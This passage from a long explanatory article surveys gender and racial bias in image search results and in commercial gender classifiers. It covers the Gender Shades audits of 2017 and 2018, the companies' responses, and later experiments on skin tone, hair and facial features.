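Leaving 11 women on the page requires no work and probably suits most users, who prefer pictures that fit the stereotype. It also gives someone who wants a typical-looking chief executive for a slide more pictures to choose from. But the page misleads anyone who assumes it is representative of the profession, and it may discourage women from considering the job.

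Matching the workforce would mean replacing 16 pictures of men with pictures of women. This would correct a factual error, and Kay and colleagues expected users to notice little difference in quality as long as the added pictures looked professional. The objection is that an accurate page preserves historical bias, since past discrimination helped produce women's 27 per cent share. It is also unclear which workforce the page should match. Pew's figure for chief executives in general would require 28 women, while the Fortune 500 figure that Suresh and Guttag used would require 5.

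Lam and colleagues also ran searches in 12 languages for 18 countries and found that, on average, few of the pictures of chief executives and professors showed women. They could not obtain comparable workforce figures for all of these countries, so they drew no conclusion about whether the pictures underrepresented women. In languages with gendered job titles, they usually searched for the masculine form because it is the usual generic term, and this may have brought up more pictures of men.

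Showing equal numbers of men and women requires no employment statistics and could, over time, weaken the belief that a job belongs to one gender. In the short term, users would probably rate the page lower, and the pictures would give a false impression of who does the work. The rule would also reduce the number of women on some pages. Nurse practitioners were 86 per cent women, so the company would have to replace about 36 of every 100 pictures with pictures of men.

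The choice of benchmark can determine whether women count as overrepresented or underrepresented on the same page of images. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) compared pictures of four professions on four digital platforms with both labour statistics and an equal split between women and men. If 70 of 100 people pictured on a page of nurse practitioners were women, women would be underrepresented relative to the labour statistics but overrepresented relative to an equal split.

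Changing the gender balance also requires a gender label for every picture. Kay and colleagues thought that software would soon label gender as accurately as people do, and that paying people to do it would not cost much more than their own study had. If the software made more mistakes with some racial groups than others, correcting the gender balance could introduce a new error by race. Even with accurate labels, counting women is not enough, because a company that used the pictures in the 2013 results to meet its target for construction workers would have added sexualised caricatures of women.

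### Character traits, where no statistic applies

*Competent Men and Warm Women* (Otterbacher, Bates and Clough, 2017) examined whether the search engine Bing shows women or men in image searches for character traits. No official statistics record how many intelligent or emotional people are women. The researchers took 68 adjectives from psychologists' research on stereotypes and searched for phrases such as "intelligent person". They requested up to 1,000 images per phrase from each of Bing's British, American, Indian and South African versions. Image-recognition software described each picture in a list of words, and a second program sorted the photographs by whether those words referred to women or men.

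In searches for "person" alone, 42 per cent of the photographs showed men and 18 per cent showed women, even where the gap was smallest. The rest showed mixed groups or people whose gender the software could not determine. The software missed somewhat more women than men, but people who labelled a British sample by hand also found about two men for every woman.

The researchers then grouped the adjectives by the gender balance of the pictures each one returned. "Ambitious", "intelligent" and "rational" were in the masculine group, and "emotional", "sensitive" and "warm" were in the feminine one. This matches the stereotype that men are competent and women are warm, but other adjectives fit it badly. "Lazy" and "gullible" were masculine, "self-confident" was feminine, and "caring" and "competitive" were neutral. "Creative" and "dominant" leaned towards women in the American and Indian results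 and towards men in the British and South African ones.

Results for masculine adjectives such as "competent" averaged 38 per cent men and 19 per cent women, close to the balance for plain "person", which already favoured men. Feminine adjectives reversed the balance, with 37 per cent women and 23 per cent men.

Otterbacher and colleagues also looked for a "backlash", a penalty for people who depart from a stereotype. In the British results, the software attached words associated with power to 64 per cent of the photographs of men in searches for "person" and 71 per cent in searches for "competent person". For women, the share fell from 35 to 26 per cent. This difference between men and women was statistically significant across the competence adjectives, though the share for women did not fall with "intelligent". But the test measured the software's descriptions, and a program that had learned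 to associate men with power could describe similar photographs of men and women differently.

The researchers argued that reproducing the existing gender balance is a choice with social consequences, and that engineers could deliberately favour equality instead. They declined to say what the right balance is, and did not claim that Bing's algorithm was itself biased. In an experiment they cite, women who saw pictures of women leaders reported higher leadership ambitions than women who saw stereotypical pictures. This result supports showing equal numbers of women and men, at least where the added pictures show women with authority.

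In March 2021, Ulloa and colleagues found that Google's image results for "person" showed about as many women as men, but the results for "intelligent person" showed only about 30 per cent women.

### Race and the sense of belonging

Pictures of work can also carry racial stereotypes. In April 2016 a Twitter user found that a Google search for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" returned mostly women of colour, while "professional hairstyles for work" returned mostly white women. Celis and Keswani (2019), in *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, collected new Google results for 96 occupations and found a gender balance similar to that found by Kay and colleagues, who had labelled only gender. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, Celis and Keswani's labellers also classified skin tone on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which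 dermatologists use.

In *An Image of Society* (2021), Metaxa and colleagues compared image results for common occupations with the gender and racial make-up of the American workforce in 2020. For an occupation with 50 per cent women, the pictures would show 42 per cent. For one with 22 per cent people of colour, which was their share of the whole workforce, the pictures would show 16 per cent. These shortfalls amount to about a sixth of women's share of the job and more than a quarter of the share held by people of colour. The figures treat gender and race separately, so they do not measure how often Black women, for example, appeared.

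The researchers found little improvement in the gender balance since the study by Kay and colleagues. Their figure of 42 per cent is within the earlier study's margin of error, so it is not evidence of a decline. They describe the interval between the studies as half a decade, counting from the earlier paper's publication in 2015, but its pictures date from 2013.

In a second study they varied the proportions of women and people of colour on a results page and asked viewers for their impressions of the occupation and whether they felt they would belong in it. The gender and race of both the people shown and the viewers affected the responses. The same page can therefore affect two people differently, which an average shift in estimates like the one Kay and colleagues measured would not reveal. Earlier, in *Gender-Inclusive Design*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues (2018) had shown people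 one of two web pages for the same introductory computing course. The text was identical, but the page whose design people perceived as masculine had a negative effect on young women.

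## The Gender Shades audit of 2017 and 2018

The Gender Shades audit tested three companies' gender classification software on darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

The Gender Shades audit grew out of an art project. As a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Joy Buolamwini was working on an installation that let people move coloured patterns across a wall by moving their heads. According to MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, its commercial face-tracking program was so unreliable with darker-skinned users that a lighter-skinned member of the team had to demonstrate the installation in public. Buolamwini, who is Black, then submitted photographs of herself to several commercial programs. Some found no face, and when the programs did find one, they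 got her gender wrong.

Joy Buolamwini ran the audit in April and May 2017 for her master's thesis. In February 2018 she published a revised version with Timnit Gebru, who by then worked at Microsoft, one of the companies in the test.

### Who was in the existing benchmarks

Developers compare their programs on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test images with known answers. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) began by examining two of them. IJB-A, which NIST released in 2015, contains pictures of 500 public figures, and its makers meant it to be geographically diverse. Adience, a 2014 benchmark for gender and age classification, uses photographs people uploaded to Flickr. One of the researchers labelled a picture of each person by skin type. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of IJB-A and 86.2 per cent of the 2,194 people in Adience whose pictures were clear enough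 to label. IJB-A included only 22 darker-skinned women, or 4.4 per cent.

A classifier with the error rates that the audit found for Microsoft would be wrong about 2.2 per cent of the time on a benchmark with IJB-A's mix of people, but 7.1 per cent of the time on one with equal numbers of darker women, darker men, lighter women and lighter men.

Other tests had similar gaps. A technology company had reported 97.35 per cent accuracy for its face matching software on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of celebrity photographs that was about 77.5 per cent male and 83.5 per cent white. NIST's 2015 test of gender classification compared people from ten places, none of them in Africa or the Caribbean.

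### Six parliaments

To find more darker-skinned women, Buolamwini and Gebru collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of six national parliaments, a set they called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark (PPB). They used politicians because politicians' names are public and parliaments publish their photographs. They picked the countries from a world ranking of women's share of parliamentary seats. Rwanda ranked first, with 61 per cent, and Senegal and South Africa were the next African countries. Sweden, Finland and Iceland also ranked high and have mostly light-skinned populations. The set contains 437 portraits from South Africa, 349 from Sweden, 197 from Finland, 149 from Senegal, 75 from Rwanda and 63 from Iceland.

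Three people, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits by gender and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. The audit used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and change over time. People who identify as Black in the United States also have a wide range of skin tones, so a benchmark of lighter-skinned Black people would not represent darker-skinned ones.

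Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin type using the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (burns very easily in the sun) to type VI (never burns). They counted types I to III as lighter and types IV to VI as darker. With two gender labels, this gave four intersectional subgroups: 271 darker women, 318 darker men, 296 lighter women and 385 lighter men.

In her thesis, *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini (2017) draws on the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw to explain why she examines gender and skin type together. In one lawsuit that Crenshaw analysed, a judge rejected Black women's claim of sex discrimination because the employer had not discriminated against women in general. An audit that reports one figure for all women can likewise miss discrimination against Black women.

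#### Coarse skin types and the Monk scale

Buolamwini and Gebru acknowledge that the Fitzpatrick scale is coarse and skewed towards light skin, since three of its six types can apply to people seen as white. Dividing it in two makes it coarser still. The thesis used an earlier set of labels, in which one assistant without dermatological training classed 310 people as type VI, 232 as type V and only 54 as type IV. The results for "darker" skin are therefore weak evidence about type IV, which Buolamwini illustrates with faces from countries including India, Peru and the Philippines.

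The shortage of people in the middle of the skin-type scale does make the grouping less sensitive to rating errors. Judging skin type from a photograph is imprecise, but a one-step mistake changes someone's group only if it crosses the line between types III and IV. By the thesis's count, only 217 of the 1,270 people were rated as one of those two types.

Researchers have since turned to the Monk Skin Tone scale, which the sociologist Ellis Monk published in 2019. It has ten tones and describes how skin looks, whereas the Fitzpatrick scale describes how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The extra tones allow finer comparisons among darker-skinned people, but the labels are still inexact. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (Matias, Lobo and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who labelled the same faces chose the same Monk tone only 38.8 per cent of the time, though they were within one tone of each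 other 88 per cent of the time. One reason is that strong light can make the darkest tone on the scale look like one of the lightest.

Matias and colleagues also used software to estimate the skin tones in widely used sets of face images. None of these sets, including those designed for fairness tests, had a substantial share of people in the darker half of the scale. The shortage that Buolamwini and Gebru found in two benchmarks in 2017 was therefore still common in 2026.

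#### Gender labels from names and appearance

The researchers assigned gender from each politician's name, title and appearance, and did not ask the politicians. For people whom official websites call Mr or Ms, this probably produced few mistakes, far too few to explain the error rates below. But a "correct" result means only that the software agreed with how other people perceived the person. The companies' documentation did not explain whether their software was meant to detect gender identity or biological sex. All three companies offered only the labels "male" and "female", so the audit could not measure how their software handled people whom neither label fits. Other researchers object to classifying gender at all, however accurate the software.

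### Error rates by subgroup

Buolamwini and Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier studies had found that face recognition systems tend to work better on people from the region where they were developed. But their benchmark included no members of Asian parliaments, so they could not test whether Face++ did better on Asian faces.

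| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Error gap (percentage points) | | 20.8 | 33.8 | 34.4 |

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates of 20.8 to 34.7 per cent. None misclassified more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men.

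Error rates for darker-skinned women were higher than the separate effects of skin type and gender would predict. Compared with lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 1.7 percentage points higher for lighter-skinned women and 6.0 points higher for darker-skinned men. If these differences simply added up, the rate for darker-skinned women would have been 7.7 per cent, but it was 20.8. For IBM, the same sum gives 18.8 per cent, but the actual rate was 34.7. This gap would not have been visible in separate figures for women and for darker-skinned people.

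Face++ was slightly more accurate for darker men than for lighter men, so dark skin alone did not cause its errors. It seems to have been biased towards the label "male", which would give it high accuracy for men of any skin type and lower accuracy for women.

The results were worse still for women with the darkest skin, type VI. MIT News reports that two of the programs misclassified 46.5 and 46.8 per cent of these women. It comments that the programs might as well have been guessing, but random guessing would also misclassify about half of the men, and none of the programs came close to that. Moving the threshold between "male" and "female" might have corrected the label for at least some darker women, but it would also have caused more errors for men.

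Customers could not change the classification thresholds, which the companies had set. Microsoft and Face++ returned only a gender label. IBM also returned a confidence score between 0 and 1, which was close to 1 for lighter-skinned people and ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A customer could have used the score to send doubtful cases to a person, but Buolamwini and Gebru wanted companies to let users set the threshold and see how each setting affected each group.

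### Microsoft's errors in counts

Multiplying Microsoft's error rates by the size of each group gives approximate numbers of people:

- darker women: 56 of 271
- darker men: 19 of 318
- lighter women: 5 of 296
- lighter men: 0 of 385

That makes 80 errors among 1,270 people, or 6.3 per cent. Darker women were 21 per cent of the people in the benchmark and accounted for 70 per cent of the errors. The same calculation for IBM gives about 154 errors, 94 of them on darker women.

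A sample of 271 women is small enough for chance to matter. The usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval gives:

20.8 ± 1.96 × √(20.8 × 79.2 ÷ 271) = 20.8 ± 4.8

Microsoft's true error rate for women like these could therefore plausibly be from 16.0 to 25.6 per cent. Its classifier made no errors on the 385 lighter men, so its true error rate for that group could plausibly be up to about 0.8 per cent. The two ranges are too far apart for chance to be a credible explanation for the gap.

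The interval accounts only for chance variation, and it assumes that the 271 women are a random sample of some larger group, but they were politicians, nearly all from three African countries. The benchmark also had no age labels, although NIST had found that gender classifiers are less accurate for older women. If the women in one parliament were older than those in another, age could explain some of the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

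The portraits were also easier to classify than most photographs because the politicians faced the camera, with neutral or smiling expressions and fairly even lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru expected higher error rates on everyday pictures, which seems likely, but their data cannot show whether the gap between groups would also widen.

#### Faces that the software did not find

The counts are approximate partly because a program may fail to find a face in a photograph, and the thesis calculated its error rates only from photographs in which the software had found one. For example, Microsoft's error rate for women in the Senegalese parliament was 17.74 per cent, or 11 out of 62. The benchmark included 64 Senegalese women, so the software must have failed to find a face in two of the photographs.

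The same calculation for the whole benchmark implies that Microsoft's software found no face in 24 portraits, all of darker-skinned people. Face++ missed 40 faces, 38 of them darker-skinned, and IBM missed 24, including 16 darker-skinned people. The thesis's error rates omit these failures and therefore understate how often the programs failed darker-skinned people. More of the missed faces were men's than women's, so counting them would also raise the error rates for darker-skinned men.

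#### Differences between the thesis and the paper

Some figures changed between the thesis and the paper. Microsoft's error rate rose from 0.9 to 2.6 per cent for all men and from 1.7 to 6.0 per cent for darker-skinned men. The revised labels are unlikely to explain these increases, because they reduced the number of men by only one.

The paper's error rate of 6.0 per cent for lighter women on Face++ also looks too low. Combined with 34.5 per cent for darker women, it would give 19.6 per cent for all women, but the paper reports 21.3 per cent. The thesis's figure of 9.9 per cent for lighter women fits better. The main result differs less between the thesis and the paper. The three companies' error rates for darker women ranged from 19.6 to 34.4 per cent in the thesis and from 20.8 to 34.7 per cent in the paper.

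### Two interchanged columns

The paper's table of results also has columns for "PPV" (positive predictive value) and "TPR" (true positive rate), and their headings appear to be the wrong way round. In standard usage, when "female" is the label of interest:

- PPV = women labelled female ÷ everyone labelled female
- TPR = women labelled female ÷ all women

The difference matters because a program can be right nearly every time it says "female" and still miss many women. The counts for darker-skinned people in the Microsoft test show this:

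| | Labelled female | Labelled male | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker women | 215 | 56 | 271 |
| Darker men | 19 | 299 | 318 |
| Total | 234 | 355 | 589 |

The PPV for darker women is 215 ÷ 234, or 91.9 per cent, and the TPR is 215 ÷ 271, or 79.3 per cent. The paper prints nearly the same numbers under the opposite headings, with a PPV of 79.2 per cent and a TPR of 92.1 per cent.

These counts assume that the published error rate is the share of women whom the software misclassified, which the IBM results can be used to check. On that assumption, IBM's PPV for darker women should be 82.3 per cent, which is the figure the paper prints as the TPR. If the headings were right, IBM's TPR for darker men would have to be about 63 per cent, but the paper gives 74.8. The text also suggests that the PPV and TPR headings are swapped, because Buolamwini and Gebru take a high TPR for women to mean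 that a prediction of "female" is likely to be correct, which is the standard meaning of PPV.

The mislabelling does not affect the paper's error rates. The paper defines them as 100 per cent minus the "PPV", but that column actually contains the TPR, so the error rates are the share of each group that the software misclassified. The thesis confirms this by giving the percentage of women each program labelled male.

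The problem does affect the column of false positive rates. The paper gives a rate of 16.3 per cent for darker women on Microsoft's classifier, but the classifier labelled 6.0 per cent of darker men as female. The paper's statement that Face++ had a false positive rate more than 13 times as high for women as for men relies on the same column.

*Are positive predictive values (PPV) a good criterion?*, a textbook section on these results, uses the standard definition of PPV and finds that the label "male" was usually wrong more often than the label "female". Among darker-skinned people, 56 of the 355 Microsoft's program labelled male were women (16 per cent), while 19 of the 234 it labelled female were men (8 per cent). The section recommends comparing programs by their error rates, because PPV also depends on how often a program uses each label. It adds that errors rose as skin darkened across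 the six-type scale, so the pattern does not depend on dividing the types into two groups.

### Whether poor photographs explain the gap

All but 19 of the 589 darker-skinned people sat in African parliaments. The European portraits tended to have higher resolution and less variation in pose, and lighting varied more in the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal. Software that was less accurate on poor photographs, regardless of skin color, would therefore have appeared less accurate on darker skin.

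To test this explanation, Buolamwini and Gebru analysed the South African portraits separately. These showed 346 darker-skinned and 91 lighter-skinned people. Their resolution was comparable to that of the European portraits, and their pose and lighting were the most consistent of the six sets. Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8 per cent of the darker women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0 per cent of the darker women and IBM's program 33.1 per cent, but neither misclassified more than 5.7 per cent of any other group. Differences between the parliaments' photographs therefore cannot explain most of the gap.

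The South African set included only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so the error rate of zero for them is an imprecise estimate. But if Microsoft's software had been as inaccurate for them as for the darker-skinned women, the chance of it making no errors on 27 portraits would have been less than one in 1,000.

The South African results only partly address the objection about image quality. Default camera settings often expose lighter skin better than darker skin, so a darker face may show less detail even when the photographer and lighting are the same. Buolamwini and Gebru thought the quality and consistency of the South African portraits made this an unlikely explanation. Microsoft's perfect score on darker South African men seems to support them, but a program that tends to label unclear faces "male" would also classify those men correctly.

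### What the audit shows about the cause

None of the companies disclosed its training data, so Buolamwini and Gebru could not establish why the programs failed. They suggest that darker skin often goes together with facial shapes, or ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data. For instance, if most of the women in the training images had long hair, a program might mislabel women from places where short hair is common.

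*Gender Shades* says that darker skin alone may not be fully responsible for the errors. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues soon reported experiments in which changing skin tone alone had little effect (*Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, 2018). Some later descriptions of Buolamwini and Gebru's view are less cautious. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) attributes to them the conjecture that a program's performance changes with gender and skin colour "all else being equal".

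In her thesis, Buolamwini tested the commercial software and a free research classifier associated with Adience, whose training data outsiders could inspect. The research classifier misclassified 36.8 per cent of darker women and 27.3 per cent of darker men, as one might expect, since 86 per cent of the people in Adience have lighter skin. But it also misclassified 31.3 per cent of lighter women and only 0.3 per cent of lighter men. Adience contains slightly more lighter women than lighter men, so a shortage of lighter women cannot explain that difference. Buolamwini concluded that representation in the training data may not be the only factor.

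IBM's representative told MIT News that data sets have a large influence and that the company had a new model. But IBM had changed both the training images and the underlying neural network, so its response doesn't settle the matter either.

Outsiders can no longer obtain the original photographs because European data protection law now covers many of them, according to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades* on the Algorithmic Justice League's website. The group, which Buolamwini founded, announced that it would release the programs' original responses instead. Other researchers could use these to check the counts, but not to find out what the companies had used for training.

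#### Representation bias and historical bias

The audit's best-supported finding about representation bias concerns the benchmarks, because Buolamwini and Gebru could count the people in them. Suresh and Guttag call harm that arises at the testing stage evaluation bias, and they say problems in image recognition often come from this or from representation bias. A shortage of darker-skinned women in the tests could explain why companies failed to notice the errors, but it would not by itself have caused them. The claim that the companies' training data had the same shortage remains an inference.

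History influenced which faces were available for benchmarks, but the audit did not measure historical bias. A label that correctly identifies a woman as a woman does not record past discrimination in the way that a hiring decision can. Buolamwini points out that in January 2017 only 11 of 193 heads of government were women, so even an accurate sample of the world's leaders would contain few women. She adds that countries with less international news coverage have fewer pictures of their public figures online, and that collectors who use face detection software to gather images may lose darker faces that the software fails to find. A benchmark can therefore lack darker-skinned women because of discrimination in politics, the way its pictures were collected, or both.

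The history of photography may also matter. If camera makers set up their products for light skin, photographs taken with them may show darker faces less clearly. A company could then collect as many pictures of darker women as of lighter men and still train its software on poorer images of the women. The audit could not test this explanation because it used existing portraits. A test would require photographing the same people with different cameras, exposure settings and lighting.

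## Repairs, a second audit and the causes of the errors, 2018 to 2026

By August 2018 all three companies in the Gender Shades audit had released new gender classifiers, and a second audit found that these made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women. The second audit also tested software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first had not covered, and found it about as inaccurate for this group as the three companies' software had been in 2017.

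### Private notice, then publicity

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) compares how the first audit was disclosed to the companies with how security researchers report a software flaw, telling the maker privately and allowing time for a repair before they publish. On 19 December 2017 the auditors sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a copy of their paper with the companies' names removed. The New York Times reported the results on 9 February 2018, when the version naming the companies was also public, and a conference presentation followed on 24 February. IBM released a new version of its system 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190.

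Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018 with the same 1,270 portraits. They added Amazon because police were using its face recognition software, and Kairos because its chief executive had responded publicly to the first audit. As before, they left out photographs in which a program found no face.

| Company | Errors on darker women, 2017 | Errors on darker women, 2018 | Error gap, 2017 (points) | Error gap, 2018 (points) |
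|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% | not tested | 31.37 |

In 2018, Microsoft's program misclassified about 4 of the 271 darker-skinned women, IBM's misclassified about 46 and Amazon's about 85. All five programs still did worst on darker-skinned women and best on lighter-skinned men.

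The repairs did not reduce the three companies' accuracy elsewhere. Error rates for the whole benchmark fell to about 0.5 per cent for Microsoft, 1.6 per cent for Face++ and 4.4 per cent for IBM. Accuracy for lighter-skinned men hardly improved, because the old programs had already classified nearly all of them correctly.

These results also make it less likely that the original gap arose because the portraits of darker-skinned women held too little detail for software to classify. The new versions classified the same portraits much better. Poor exposure may still have made the task harder for the old versions.

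### How a confidence threshold changes the result

IBM reported that its new software had an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker women, much lower than the 16.97 per cent that Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM had tested the software on its own set of portraits, assembled by the same method, and had counted only the labels that the software gave with at least 99 per cent confidence. The auditors accepted whichever label the software rated more likely.

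This confidence threshold determines which labels are counted, and is different from the threshold T that separates "male" from "female". Suppose that a program labels 1,000 women. It labels 700 of them with at least 99 per cent confidence and gets 24 of those wrong, and it gets 146 of the other 300 wrong.

- error rate above the threshold = 24 ÷ 700 = 3.4 per cent
- error rate for everyone = (24 + 146) ÷ 1,000 = 17 per cent

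Both figures are correct. The first applies to a customer who has a person check the 300 doubtful photographs, and the second to one whose product uses every label. A company that publishes only the first should also publish how many people in each group fall below the threshold, because a program can reach a low error rate by leaving the people who are hard to classify unlabelled.

IBM's portraits differed somewhat from the auditors', which might also have affected the result. But Muthukumar and colleagues, most of whom worked at IBM, tested the company's August 2018 service on their own copy of the benchmark and counted every label. The service misclassified 17.5 per cent of darker women, close to the auditors' figure, so the threshold probably accounts for most of the difference between IBM's result and the auditors'. The service also gave some darker women a score above 0.9 for "male",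 and a threshold of 90 per cent would not have excluded those errors.

A strict confidence threshold can widen the accuracy gap between groups. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested how accurately software from Amazon and Clarifai labelled the gender of people with and without Down syndrome. Accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower for people with Down syndrome on Amazon's software and 4 points lower on Clarifai's. When the researchers considered only labels with at least 99 per cent confidence, the gaps grew to 24 and 15 points.

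### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the second audit in January 2019. Matt Wood, an executive in its cloud computing business, wrote that the auditors had tested facial analysis, which describes a face, and that their results did not measure the accuracy of face matching, the task that matters to the police. He added that they had not used the latest version of the software, and that Amazon recommended a 99 per cent confidence threshold for police work. Amazon's own test of a newer version, on more than 12,000 images, had found no significant difference in gender classification between ethnic groups.

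Buolamwini replied that the audit had tested the product customers could buy in August 2018. She asked who appeared in the images behind Amazon's accuracy claims, since a large test set can still contain few darker-skinned women. She also argued that a company with one biased face product had reason to check the others.

Amazon was right to separate the two tasks, and Raji and Buolamwini warn that an improvement in one may not carry over to the other. But the objection is no defense of the gender classifier, which Amazon was also selling. A recommended threshold for police searches also does not show how accurate that classifier is for customers who use its labels without filtering them. Amazon could have shown whether the newer version had closed the gap by publishing its error rates for the four subgroups on the auditors' portraits.

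In response to an earlier test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon had argued more broadly that people's quality of life would be worse if society outlawed new technology because someone might abuse it. Measuring error rates cannot settle that argument, which is about whether to ban face recognition.

### Whether naming the companies caused the repairs

Raji and Buolamwini conclude that the audit motivated the companies to act. They point out that companies named together know their competitors' results are also public, so one company's repair puts pressure on the others. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when announcing their new versions, and the largest improvements were for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. This is good evidence that the audit influenced at least those two companies.

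The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody tested their software on the benchmark in 2017, so their error rates may have risen, fallen or stayed the same since then. If Amazon's had been 50 per cent, for example, a fall to 31.4 per cent would have been a larger improvement than IBM's. The auditors also did not choose at random which companies to name, and five companies are too few to average out differences in staff, money and release schedules.

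The timing makes it unclear how much naming the companies contributed to the repairs. IBM already had updated results when the auditors published theirs, so it must have started work before the newspapers named it. It may have been responding to the private notice or the prospect of bad publicity, or the project may already have been under way. Kairos knew about the audit and took part in the public debate, yet its software still misclassified 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women.

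The companies might also have improved their software mainly for this one benchmark. The auditors had not given them the portraits, but the paper described how to collect them, and IBM had done so. A program that a developer repeatedly adjusts to do well on one set of photographs may do less well on others, a problem called overfitting. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge this possibility and propose a test on a separate set of faces with a similar mix of people.

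### Skin tone, hair and facial structure

The companies attributed their repairs largely to better data. IBM wrote that AI systems are only as effective as their training data, and Microsoft and Kairos made similar statements. None of them revealed exactly what it had added or changed, so outsiders could not tell which features of the women's faces had caused the errors. Two groups of researchers tried to find out by altering one feature at a time.

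Muthukumar and colleagues began with skin tone. They converted their copies of the portraits to a format that stores brightness separately from hue, and found that lighter and darker skin differed almost entirely in brightness. They then lightened darker faces and darkened lighter ones without changing the rest of the face. One method shifted the brightness of all the skin by the same amount. A slower method matched the spread of brightness to that of another person's skin and produced more natural pictures.

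Most scores from IBM's classifier barely changed. Lightening the faces of the 212 darker women corrected 5 labels with the first method and 9 with the second. Darkening the faces of 296 lighter women caused no new errors with the first method and 2 with the second. The researchers concluded that skin type alone had a minimal effect.

The paper's own figures allow for a small effect. The more natural method corrected the classification of nine of the 212 women. The classifier had misclassified only 33 to 37 of them, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses, so the method corrected about a quarter of the errors.

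Hair length looked more important at first, because 29 of 33 misclassified darker women had short hair. The researchers sorted the women's portraits by hair length:

| | Darker women | Lighter women |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, short hair | 75% | 90% |
| Accuracy, long hair | 92% | 99.5% |
| Share with short hair | 72% | 46% |

Short hair made errors more likely in both groups, and more of the darker women had it. But the classifier was also less accurate for darker women than for lighter women with hair of the same length. A short calculation shows how much of the gap the difference in hairstyles can explain:

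- accuracy for lighter women = 0.46 × 90 + 0.54 × 99.5 = 95.1 per cent
- accuracy for lighter women if 72 per cent had short hair = 0.72 × 90 + 0.28 × 99.5 = 92.7 per cent
- accuracy for darker women = 0.72 × 75 + 0.28 × 92 = 79.8 per cent

Hairstyles account for about 2.5 points of the 15.4-point gap between the two groups. The estimate is rough because the accuracy figures by hair length imply more errors than the paper's overall rates do.

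Muthukumar and colleagues then cropped the portraits so tightly that no hair remained, and trained new classifiers on faces cropped in the same way. One of these correctly classified 80.6 per cent of lighter women and 66.3 per cent of darker women. Something in the face alone was therefore enough to produce a gap. Hair may still have affected the commercial program's results, since the images it processed included hair.

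To find out which facial features mattered, the researchers trained another classifier on 162,768 pictures of celebrities and searched each portrait for the smallest set of features that would produce the same label. For women these were mostly the lips, eyes and cheeks, often with visible make-up, and for men the nose and forehead. The researchers suggest that a program that learns what women look like mainly from light-skinned celebrities will do worse on women with differently shaped cheekbones and lips, or without make-up. This explanation fits the errors, but they did not test it by changing the shape of anyone's face. The features also came from their own classifier, which may have worked differently from IBM's.

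#### Experiments with artificial faces

For *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan and three co-authors, all affiliated with Amazon Web Services, used an image generator to make 1,000 sets of eight matched faces. The faces in each set differed in skin tone, hair length and gender but were otherwise as similar as the generator allowed. Because the generator did not always produce what the researchers intended, five people rated each feature of each picture, and the researchers used these ratings as the correct answers. They removed unrealistic and ambiguous faces, and then children and teenagers, which left 5,335 pictures.

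The researchers tested two classifiers of their own because commercial software can change without notice. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both made the most errors on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the artificial faces, both misclassified women more often than men, and women with short hair more often than women with longer hair. Changing the skin tone had no consistent effect. When the researchers analysed all the features together in a statistical model, they also found effects of age, facial hair and make-up, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

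The researchers argue that the parliamentary benchmark cannot be used to separate the effect of hair length from that of skin color, because it contains almost no lighter-skinned women with short hair. On this view, engineers should repair the software by collecting more pictures of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, rather than more of darker-skinned women in general.

Their method has weaknesses that affect this conclusion. When the generator made a darker-skinned face look female, it tended to add earrings, which nobody had rated. A classifier could use the earrings as a clue and appear more accurate on darker-skinned women than it was. The generator had also learned mostly from light-skinned faces. If it produced faces that resembled them in everything but skin color, the experiment would have missed any errors caused by differences in facial structure.

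The two studies disagree about hair but agree that skin tone alone explains little. Both come from researchers at companies the audits had criticised, though they describe their methods in enough detail for others to check. The original errors could still be related to race, because a classifier that fails on facial features or hairstyles common among Black women fails Black women more often, even if changing their skin colour in a photograph does not change its answer.

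### Whether balanced data closes the gap

The shortage of darker-skinned women in the training data may not fully explain why the programs failed. In the most direct experiments, which concern other image-recognition tasks, training on equal numbers of each group was not enough to produce equal accuracy. The shortage remains a common explanation, and *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) still describes the failure as "rooted in training data imbalance and evaluation practices".

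#### Objects and activities

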